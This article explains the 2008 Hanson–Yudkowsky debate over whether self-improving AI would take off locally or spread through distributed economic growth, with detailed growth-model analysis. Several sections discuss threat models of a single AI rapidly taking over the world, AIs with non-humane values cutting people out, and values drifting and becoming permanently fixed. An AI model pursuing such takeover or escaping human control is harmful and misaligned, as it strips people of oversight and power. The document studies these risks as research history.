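# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky Debate: Local Intelligence Explosion or Distributed Economic Growth

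## What was the 2008 debate about?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was an exchange of blog posts between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how machine intelligence would arrive. Most of it ran in November and December 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project, starting with a tiny share of the world's resources, might improve its own system so fast that it outgrew everybody else, which writers on AI call a local takeoff. Hanson expected distributed growth, in which progress might be very fast but many parties would share in it because they trade with and copy one another. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), a free ebook, is the main record of the dispute and consists mostly of the posts and some of the two men's comments.

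The debate concerned an idea that goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual task, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. The feedback that drives it, in which improvements add to the ability to make further improvements, is called recursion. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about two questions that Good's argument leaves open: how long each round of improvement would take, and whether one machine would go through the rounds alone or thousands would go through them together. Their slang for a very fast intelligence explosion was "foom", which is not an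 acronym.

### The people and the blog

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason's contributor page *Robin Hanson*, before he moved to economics and became an associate professor at George Mason University. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then named the Singularity Institute, a non-profit he had helped to found in 2000 that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, wrote two guest posts on brain emulation, and James Miller, an economist at Smith College, wrote one guest post.

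Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make and how to correct them, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Overcoming Bias*. The blog's subject shaped their argument, because both men took seriously a theorem of Robert Aumann's, which the statistician Olle Häggström explains in a review of the ebook, *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013). Under this theorem, two ideally rational people who start from the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's estimates cannot continue to disagree. Hanson and Yudkowsky continued to disagree, which suggested that at least one of them was reasoning badly, so several of the December posts discuss the disagreement itself and hardly mention AI.

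### The course of the exchange

In June 2008, before the main debate, Hanson published an article on the economics of the subject in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. On 20 June he followed it with a blog post that forecast the next jump in world growth from the record of earlier ones. Yudkowsky responded with *The Outside View's Domain*, a parable about how far such forecasting can reach. On 23 June he gave a fuller statement in "Optimization and the Singularity", which he called a "down payment" on his views. Hanson answered it the same day, and then both left on trips. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists Yudkowsky's post under its original title, but the ebook replaces "Singularity", which can also mean a general speeding-up of technology, with "Intelligence Explosion".

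Hanson reopened the subject on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. The company plans to build tools that improve its own tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Over the next few days he compared UberTool with computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team, which built tools in the 1960s to improve its own toolmaking, and asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better. On 18 November Yudkowsky posted a defence of his way of forecasting, and Hanson posted "Setting the Stage", a list of their agreements and disagreements.

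In the next important post, "AI Go Foom", Hanson tried to state Yudkowsky's argument. The ebook dates it 10 November 2008, but it must be later, because Hanson opens by quoting the last lines of "Setting the Stage" and complaining that they drew no response. A later rereading thread, *[SEQ RERUN] AI Go Foom*, gives 19 November. The ebook's order cannot settle the date because, as Häggström notes, it is mostly but not strictly chronological. The two June posts, for example, come directly after "AI Go Foom".

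After that, the posts came almost daily. Hanson described his favoured scenario in "Emulations Go Foom", which *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom* dates to 22 November. He began to wrap up on 7 December, saying that the discussion had taken more time than he had planned, and asked "What Core Argument?" on 10 December. The next day Yudkowsky answered a slightly earlier post of Hanson's, "Two Visions of Heritage", with a bare list of his positions, "What I Think, If Not Why", and he closed on 15 December with "Not Taking Over the World". Neither man changed his mind. They debated again in person in June 2011, and in 2013 MIRI published the ebook, which reprints about fifty posts from less than five weeks and adds a transcript of the 2011 meeting, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. MIRI was Yudkowsky's employer, though each chapter links to the original post and its full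 comments.

### What they agreed on, and the two estimates

In "Setting the Stage", Hanson describes wide agreement between himself and Yudkowsky. Both thought that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it already deserved attention. They thought it would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest that it would arrive in the next few decades. They agreed that long historical trends are only suggestive about the future, and that mathematics and deep insight can be powerful compared with trend-fitting and crude analogy. They also agreed that the silly things many people say about the subject are no reason to believe the opposite. Both wanted somebody to be working on "friendly" machine intelligence, by which Yudkowsky means a system whose goals lead it to act well towards people.

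They saw two feasible routes. One was whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular human brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy, or "em", behaves as that person would. The other was de novo AI, which people design or train without copying a brain. In 2008 the debaters called it hand-coded AI, and Hanson described it as resting on "a few big and lots of little insights". Hanson guessed that emulation would take two to six decades and would come first. Yudkowsky thought hand-coded AI was more likely to come first, a difference Hanson called modest.

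Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded system would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". In the replies that the ebook reprints, Yudkowsky neither confirmed nor corrected that figure. He objected only that Hanson gave him too much credit for an idea that was Good's.

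These probabilities are for a narrowly defined event. A rise that was gradual, came with warning, or was shared by many projects would not count. Hanson could therefore put the probability below 1% and still expect an upheaval larger than the industrial revolution. He also thought the problem was worth working on despite the low probability. In the comments on the last post, he told Yudkowsky that he approved of his work on it and objected only that people who overestimate the scenario would neglect other important ones. In practice, much of the disagreement between 1% and 10% is about how much attention the scenario should get.

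Hanson attributed the disagreement to their different methods. He applied standard ideas from the study of economic growth to an unusual subject, while Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had developed himself, which few other analysts had adopted or tested. This is close to the contrast between the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar past cases, and the inside view, which forecasts from a model of the causes in the particular case. But Hanson disliked that framing and preferred to ask which abstractions are useful for which purpose.

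### The two positions

In "AI Go Foom" Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's case roughly as follows. A machine can rewrite all of its code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A machine therefore improves itself faster, and faster still as it gets smarter. Whatever grows faster wins in the end, so with a large enough advantage one computer might go within days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. In a correction he said he wrote in a rush, Yudkowsky emphasised the shape of the growth curve more than its rate. Evolution built human brains and human brains built science, but until now the products have hardly ever improved the process that made them. An AI that spends much of its effort on improving its own methods does this. He compared it to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance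 covered grows linearly, but if the speed rises in proportion to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He expected an AI's growth curve either to be flat, below some threshold of ability, or to go foom, above it. He added in a closing list that such a mind would need fairly little data and computation, that intelligence is mostly a matter of good architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights, which a small group could in principle have.

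Hanson argued in his closing posts that most of what makes minds and economies capable is a vast stock of modular "content" that competing parties have built up piece by piece, and that changes to basic architecture are rarer. If AIs improve in the same way, a large community of developers with real customers would share standards and content, and the whole AI sector could grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. He accepted that feedback loops exist. Economies contain dozens of factors that speed each other up, yet their growth is usually steady and exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He argued that anyone can derive infinite growth by picking two such factors and leaving out diminishing returns. A real foom would need a loop "much stronger than contrary muting effects", and he had seen no evidence of one. AI research also did not seem to him to produce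 powerful architectural insights in quick succession.

### Three questions in one

The posts often mix three questions: how fast growth would be, how widely people would share in it, and whether the result would be safe for them. Answering one does not answer the others.

Yudkowsky's arguments about recursion and Hanson's arguments about past trends both concern takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or modest economic effect, to far beyond it. Two numbers help describe when self-improvement takes off. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads on average to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of one further improvement. If k is above 1, the process sustains itself. The returns exponent r, which comes from later work, is the number of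 times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the software does the research and r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than the word "foom" suggests. Hanson thought a new growth mode was likely within a century. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy or population doubles at a roughly steady rate, as under farming or industry. He expected world growth to become two or three orders of magnitude faster after a transition of several years, but he rejected a much steeper rise inside one project. In "What Core Argument?" he put Yudkowsky's claim at over twenty orders of magnitude of growth in roughly a week, which is about sixty doublings, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky said this did not sound right. He had in mind some years to bring an AI to the critical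 point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before it had nanotechnology (machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules), and more after that. Part of the disagreement was about units. Hanson was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output. By that measure, an AI able to take over a world of billions must have about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person, and it starts out with much less than one person.

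For Hanson, "the real sticking point" was how widely the gains would spread. His arguments about trade, shared standards and information leakage (the spread of an innovation to competitors through copying, hiring, publication or sale) concern this question more than the overall pace. Yudkowsky's arguments for a loop that runs mostly inside one system also concern it, since such a system would need little from outsiders. In the extreme case, a local takeoff could produce a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world, with no effective rival. Pace still matters here because rivals need time to notice and respond. Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson answered that if the AI were visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project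 secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

Almost from the start, the debate mixed the question of safety with that of concentration of power. On 16 November Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest and called the post "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky objected that the title should have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff", because a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if its goals were good. Hanson then reworded the post. Yudkowsky worried about goals for separate reasons. He thought that by default researchers with shallow insights would build the system, that its values might drift as it changed itself, and that they would then become permanently fixed. The argument for a fast local takeoff doesn't establish these claims.

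A takeoff shared by many machines could also go badly. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun one another than that all of them together will not outrun people. He added that AIs without humane values would gain by cutting people out of the system. Hanson replied that the AIs would need property and law to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate humans while preserving those institutions. He also asked why anyone should assume that an AI not explicitly designed to be friendly would be purely selfish.

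## What does the history of economic growth predict?

Hanson based his belief that a new growth mode was coming on estimates of world output that go back two million years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides that history into a few modes, with a jump in the growth rate between one and the next. If the jumps resemble one another, their sizes and spacing give a rough forecast of the next one. In June 2008 Hanson used this forecast to argue that the world economy might some day double every few weeks. He also argued from the same history that no single party would take most of the gain.

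### The growth modes

Direct estimates of world output cover only the last century or two. For earlier dates, Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred income per person from how fast the population was growing. For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long relied on population estimates published in 1960. Hanson replaced these with two newer estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Hanson's final series has 54 points, and only those two are older than 10,000 BC.

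Hanson first fitted the series as a sum of four exponentials. Each term grows at its own constant rate, so a faster-growing term eventually outweighs the slower ones even if it starts tiny. Three of the terms had an obvious meaning. Output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters, every 860 years among farmers and every 15 years under modern industry. The remaining term doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903. Hanson suspected it appeared only because a plain sum cannot reproduce a slow changeover from farming to industry.

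Hanson preferred a model with three terms, which combines each new mode with the old economy using the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one. When a is 1, the two outputs are added together. A higher a makes the switch to the faster mode more abrupt, and an a close to 0 makes it more gradual. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He found this reasonable because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming. In this model, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy was taking about 15 years to double, much longer than the industrial figure, because in the model the present falls in the middle of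 a long transition to industry.

### From fifteen years to a few weeks

Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the next jump would be about as large as the earlier ones. He counted the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as a mode before hunting. In his preferred model, the doubling time then shrank about 150-fold from brains to hunting, 250-fold from hunting to farming and 145-fold from farming to industry. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson worked through a case in which such a mode first became noticeable in 2041. In that case, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040.

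The four-term model yields a very different result from the same data. It splits the industrial revolution in two, which adds two small jumps to the list, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. With a starting doubling time of 15 years, output in the next mode might then double in anywhere from about three weeks to four years. The most startling part of the forecast therefore depends on counting the industrial revolution as a single jump. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an earlier message by Hanson (1998), gave a range of one month to four years.

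Hanson brought the argument to a wider public in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, using rounder numbers. Output had doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so growth had sped up by a factor of 250 and then of 60. He wrote that a similar jump would bring the doubling time down to "somewhere from a week to a month". That range does not quite match his figures, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. Starting from the older paper's 6.3 years instead gives roughly a week to a month.

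| Mode | Four-term model | Three-term model | 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next mode (forecast) | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The date of the next jump is even less certain than its size. Hanson counted about nine doublings of output under hunting, seven under farming and already ten under industry. By that count, a new growth mode was overdue. If industry lasts for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, the jump would come around 2075. He also tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-term model then predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-term model predicted only 22-fold,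 because it put the full arrival of industry at 2060 instead of 2020. Its doubling time for industry hardly changed, and Hanson concluded that such models estimate growth rates better than dates.

Growth since then has not supported the 6.3-year figure. In the three-term model, industry overtakes the older economy in 2020. The growth rate at that point is the average of the farming and industrial rates, which gives a doubling time of between twelve and thirteen years. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, world output took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The economy was therefore not speeding up towards a doubling every six years, and the forecast of one or two weeks depends on that estimate.

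The evidence for the hunting mode is also weak. Growth from ten thousand people to four million over two million years is between eight and nine doublings, or one every 230,000 years, but this average between two endpoints doesn't show that growth was steady. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later examined Hanson's prehistoric figures in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He pointed out that the figure for two million years ago comes from genetic evidence about a breeding population, which may have been much smaller than the total population. The half-million figure seems to contain an arithmetic mistake. The correct product of the inhabited area and population density in its source is 9.65 million, more than twice Hanson's population for the eve of farming. Roodman went back to the figures from 1960, which happen to give a similar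 average doubling time of about 200,000 years. In another post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

Hanson was not certain of the forecast, either. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series stopped, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. The published version of his magazine article made him sound surer than he was. In its opening, he expects a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he wrote on his blog that his last draft had said only that one "may follow" and might be "just as dramatic".

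### Separate modes or smooth acceleration?

Other researchers have fitted the same history with a single smooth curve. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, but in hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If y is the size of the economy, the growth rate is s × y^B, where s is a constant and B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Growth is exponential when B is 0, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date when B is above 0. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Hanson also tried a hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. Its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his growth modes.

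The economist Michael Kremer gave the smooth curve a firmer basis in 1993. In his model, more people produce more ideas, everyone can use each idea, and better technology supports more people. Kremer compared the population at each date since one million BC with how fast it grew afterwards. Using data up to 1960, just before birth rates began to fall worldwide, he estimated B at 1.22, which means that doubling the population would more than double its growth rate.

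Roodman improved the statistics by letting random shocks affect later growth, as when an epidemic delays an invention by centuries. His preferred fit, to world output since 10,000 BC, has a B of 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. In this model, output almost certainly reaches infinity eventually, with a median date of 2047. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar relationship, equivalent to a B of between 0.5 and 0.75. But the date of the explosion depends heavily on the centuries used for the extrapolation. Growth between about 1 and 500 AD gives a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 gives one around 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 gives one in the late twentieth century.

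Output cannot become infinite, so Roodman took the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that matters when growth is very fast, such as the limited supply of energy and natural resources. In one simulation he let production use up resources, and output soared and then fell to zero. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look, and that it could either speed up greatly or collapse.

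His own checks also show that growth ran above the smooth curve's predictions during the first century of the industrial revolution and has fallen further and further below them since 1960. Without random shocks, world output would have to double within about nine years of 2019 to reach infinity in 2047 with a B of 0.55, but the previous doubling took 19 years. Hanson's growth modes would produce a burst of acceleration followed by a levelling-off, so the last two centuries fit his account better than they fit a smooth curve.

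That is weaker support than it may seem. Hanson's models have eight adjustable numbers each, while a hyperbolic curve has about three, so his should fit better whether or not the modes are real. Roodman formally tested his curve against a single exponential, which it beat easily, but he did not test it against a series of exponentials in that comparison. Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* took up the question in 2020. In a comment there, someone who appears to be Roodman complains that hardly anyone in this field measures how well their models fit, and names Garfinkel and Hanson among those who do not. Better statistics could not do much about the early data, though. Roodman used an indicator that puts the uncertainty in world population at 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. With errors of that size, nobody can tell whether the growth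 rate rose gradually or stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

Economists have also questioned whether the plateaus are exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly declines. He also found that the yearly increase became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) confirmed the pattern across countries and periods and found that professional forecasts follow it too. These results weaken Hanson's assumption that an era has one natural percentage growth rate that can be compared with the next era's, but they do not directly refute his modes, because productivity is only one part of world output.

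The record therefore does not favour either separate modes or smooth acceleration clearly enough to support a forecast. It does show that growth has sped up enormously over ten thousand years, and that constant growth is recent and has lasted a fairly short time. This is a good reason not to rule out another large acceleration, but it does not show whether output would then double in two weeks or in four years.

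### Why machine labour could speed up growth

Hanson also gave a reason to expect faster growth that does not depend on the shape of any curve. He argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that most innovations improve one small part of the economy and so barely change its growth rate. Manufacturing made up less than 10% of American output, for example, so even a revolution in manufacturing would have a limited effect. Human labour is different, because wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. If machines could do most human jobs, even without being smarter than people, firms could build new workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which might by itself double or quadruple growth. Computing had also been getting cheaper much faster than the economy was growing, and a faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers.

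Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* explores a version of this idea with a simple growth model. At first, computers take only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Later they take most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson's growth-modes paper cites this work for the estimate that doubling times might fall to "a year or so, or even much less". A doubling time of one year would be a huge change, but it is far longer than the two weeks he estimated from past transitions.

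Roodman's theoretical work supports the same conclusion. In standard growth models, steady growth appears only if some input, such as population, grows at a fixed rate that nothing else in the model affects. If output feeds back into every input, growth typically either dies away or accelerates. In rich countries, higher output no longer speeds up population growth. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while the country grew much richer. Machine workers could restore the feedback, since a richer economy could build more of them. Roodman regards AI as the most plausible cause of a great increase in output. However, this argument concerns the world's total labour, so it would apply equally whether one company or thousands owned the machines.

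### Who gained from earlier transitions

In *Outside View of Singularity* (20 June 2008), Hanson argued that the advantage of getting into a new growth mode first had shrunk with each transition. The first form of life left no trace of any other, and humans left their closest relatives far behind. The gains from farming and industry spread more evenly. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe gained a good deal on everyone else. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

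Hanson suggested several causes. One is that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy. With generations of 25 years, a doubling took about 9,000 generations under hunting, 36 under farming and less than one under industry, so the pioneers' descendants have had less and less time to multiply before others caught up. He admitted that this trend depends on the length of a generation, and software that copies itself in minutes would reverse it. Another cause is interdependence. Groups that rely on one another for supplies cannot easily displace each other, and networks of such groups have grown larger.

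Hanson put most weight on information leakage. A useful innovation spreads only as its owners replace everyone else, unless other lineages can copy it, in which case they survive and share the benefit. In November 2008 he attributed the great leads of life over non-life, and of humans over other animals, mainly to "the enormous difficulty of leaking innovation info across those boundaries". Farmers and industrialists leaked much more information and so had far smaller leads.

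This explanation fits the cases, but it assumes much of what Hanson needed to show about AI. A hunter could learn to sow by watching a farmer, but other apes could not acquire a human brain by watching humans. Whether outsiders could understand and use an innovation mattered much more than when it appeared. Extending the trend to AI therefore requires deciding whether rivals could copy the leading system's discoveries, which one cannot infer from the trend itself. A reader commenting on the June post made a similar point, that competitors could easily reverse-engineer farming and industrial methods but would struggle to do so with code that never leaves its owner's server.

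Carl Shulman objected in November that companies and armies keep secrets, often for months and sometimes for years. Hanson replied that he had never denied this and had claimed only that human projects leak much more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but an AI project could leak far more than that and still keep a decisive lead.

A lead of a given length also matters more when the leader grows faster. If output doubles every 15 years, a one-year lead is an advantage of about 5%. If output doubles every month, the same lead is twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. Hanson's June argument avoids this difficulty by assuming that the lead is a fixed fraction of the doubling time, so it shrinks from years to days as growth speeds up. This could happen if the machines that speed up research speed up copying just as much. But no past transition involved doubling times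 anywhere near a month, so the historical record can't be used to test this assumption.

Yudkowsky also explained the same history differently. He thought human brains had taken over, and Engelbart's team had not, because the brains were better able to turn their own results into further improvement. On this view, a self-improving AI would resemble the first humans more than the first farmers, even though it would come later. Three or four cases are too few to decide between this explanation and Hanson's. The sharing argument does show that a new growth mode need not belong to a single winner, so speed alone does not imply a takeover, but it gives little reason to think that AI will be shared.

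### Yudkowsky's objection to the graph

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was comparing self-improving AI with the wrong events. He said that farming "sets too low a standard" and that only the origin of life was an event of the right size. He wrote that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson answered that he had grouped the events because each was a sudden rise in the growth rate of a system whose capacity depends mainly on knowledge, and that economists had studied such systems for decades.

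Yudkowsky's deeper objection was to what Hanson measured. By optimization he meant the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly assembled car parts would almost never form a vehicle, so producing a car takes a great deal of optimization. Evolution and human brains both optimize, but their products have rarely changed how they do it. Modern engineers have much the same brains as the first farmers, so a graph of output against time can look regular for thousands of years. Yudkowsky wanted a graph comparing the optimization put in with the optimized products that came out. If an AI used its products to improve its own ability to search, that relation might not change, but output over time would still take a completely different course from anything in history.

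Yudkowsky gave the example of drugs that each add five points to a person's IQ. If these were the next great invention, he could believe that the economy would come to double every seven years or so. With a self-improving AI that had molecular nanotechnology, he thought it should double much faster than once a month. It seemed absurd to him to predict a doubling time of one month in both cases. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. He claimed only that the historical record was a guide when one did not know which invention would come next, not that every invention would have the same effect. This is a fair defence of the forecast, but an average over many possible inventions does not show how fast growth would be if the next one were a machine that redesigns itself.

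Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's view. He reasoned that if changes to the optimizing process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and found that only perhaps two of them fitted this prediction. The later arrivals of humans, farming and industry had sped up growth by similar amounts. Writing seemed to result from farming rather than cause it, and scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution.

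Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into his theory. He had never claimed that an innovation's impact depends only on whether it changes the optimizing process, and he denied that population or output measures optimization well. For example, a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better may replace the old kind, but a fixed supply of prey will then support fewer wolves, even though their design is better. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to.

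Yudkowsky never measured optimization power for any period, so his preferred graph remained a thought experiment, and he said it supported only loose, qualitative predictions. His objection still seriously weakens the case for using growth modes as a limit on AI. Every rate in Hanson's series after the age of brain growth, like the data behind the smooth curves, comes from a world in which human or near-human brains did all the inventing. Neither can show how fast improvement would be once the inventor itself could be rebuilt.

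## Why might an AI that improves itself speed away?

Yudkowsky expected AI to break with the past because it could redesign its own thinking. It would then be changing the process that does the inventing, the one thing that had so far stayed almost fixed. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint about ten posts in which Yudkowsky builds this case, along with Hanson's replies, mostly short comments.

### Optimization and the protected level

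Yudkowsky defined an optimization process as one that hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. He measured its strength by how unlikely a random try would be to do as well. Forty bits of optimization, for example, means a result so good that matching it by chance would take about a trillion tries on average. Natural selection's target is efficient replication, whereas people have much more complicated preferences.

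He then distinguished the object level from the meta level. The object level is the things that the process improves, such as cats and butterflies. The meta level is the structure of the process itself, which for most animals is a cycle of mutation, recombination, reproduction and selection. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than that cycle. Cats also have brains that learn, but what a cat learns disappears when it dies, so cat brains have had little cumulative effect. Human brains were the first that could both design a wide range of things and pass on their skills, through language and writing, so that later designs built on earlier ones. They also work much faster than natural selection, which takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

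Yet neither process has changed its own workings much. Yudkowsky compared the meta level to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and called it protected because those programs do not rewrite it. He allowed a few exceptions, namely cells, DNA and sex, which all changed how natural selection operates. Biologists divide the history of life by them, though he thought a good programmer would come up with such ideas in ten minutes. Writing and science changed how people use their brains but not the brains themselves. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, did not start to think that way automatically.

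An AI might have no protected level of this kind. Yudkowsky gave the example of asking an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This looks like an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI's own memory uses the old method, the AI can install the new one in itself. Its solution to an object-level problem then becomes a change at the meta level, and it can tackle the next problem with a better mind.

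Hanson objected that the ability to rewrite one's own meta level does not guarantee the wisdom to do it usefully, so an innovation that provided only the ability might not be very dramatic. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a weak AI would get nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. They disagreed about whether, once an AI was good enough to make some useful changes to itself, those changes would lead to many more.

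### The test against history

If changes to the meta level are so powerful, they should have left a mark on history. Hanson had tested this view, which he called "meta-level determinism", and found little sign of such a mark in the fossils or the growth record. He explained the later jumps, to farming and industry, without appealing to new ways of thinking. In his opinion, farming began when people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live off the land near one place, and industry began when the economy was large and dense enough for networks of specialists to form.

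According to Yudkowsky, the speed of optimization depends on resources, efficiency and slope. Resources include the number of animals in which a useful mutation might occur. Efficiency is how much searching those resources allow, which depends on the structure of the optimizer. Slope is how many good improvements lie close to the present design. An ordinary innovation can have an enormous effect by opening up a region full of further improvements. Animals with many specialised cells were an innovation of this kind, and natural selection went on working as before. Sorting events in early life on this basis, Yudkowsky counted sex as a clear change to the meta level, said the classification of cells was a matter of taste, and joked when he reached DNA that his categories were already breaking down.

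He also explained why such changes might be rare even if they were powerful. A mutation spreads only if it helps the animals that carry it within a generation or two. Natural selection therefore cannot favour a better way of evolving for benefits that would come a thousand generations later, as a designer could.

Even a strong effect might not show up in the records Hanson used. Yudkowsky would have looked at how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, or at how much genetic information a species can maintain, but both are hard to infer from fossils or population totals. He cited the biologist George Williams, who in the 1960s had questioned the usual measures of evolutionary progress. The liver fluke, a supposedly simple parasite, has a far more complicated life cycle than a frog. Yudkowsky saw the same difficulty in economics. A machine that cuts production costs by 30% may earn its owner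 almost nothing, because competition passes the savings on to customers.

Hanson asked why anyone should worry that a future change to the meta level would cause an acceleration if past changes had no visible connection with past accelerations. He later accepted that such changes might well be larger than average, provided Yudkowsky agreed that much else mattered too. Yudkowsky's three factors are sensible, but without measurements they could fit almost any historical record. Hanson's test therefore doesn't refute the theory, and the record doesn't support it much either. Yudkowsky said his thesis was more about what would happen when recursion was added to a history that had mostly lacked it.

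### Five sources of sudden progress

Yudkowsky gave five reasons to expect jumps in an AI's progress. He discussed cascades, cycles and insight in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008), and recursion and "magic" in a post the next day.

In a cascade, one development makes a second easier, which in turn makes a third easier. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and then to writing. It also produced surpluses that supported cities and full-time specialists. Yudkowsky guessed that something similar had happened to human ancestors, as better models of other people's minds led to better models of their own, then to language, and then to politics that rewarded cleverness. This could look sudden in the record even if natural selection had not become any stronger. But he admitted that it is very difficult to predict which developments will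 cascade. Hanson found it implausible that writing was the main reason for faster growth after farming. He thought specialization was a more promising explanation, but still hard to see in the evidence.

A cycle is a very regular cascade, in which the output of a process becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k, a term from nuclear physics, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, the team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. The radiation rose and levelled off after each pull until, in mid-afternoon,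 it kept rising. With k at 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

With a slightly lower k, the reaction would not have kept growing. If k had been 0.9994, each initial split would have led to a chain of about 1,700 splits on average before dying out. Yudkowsky's point was that steadily adding to a system can suddenly change what it does, so an AI might improve very little for years and then cross a similar threshold.

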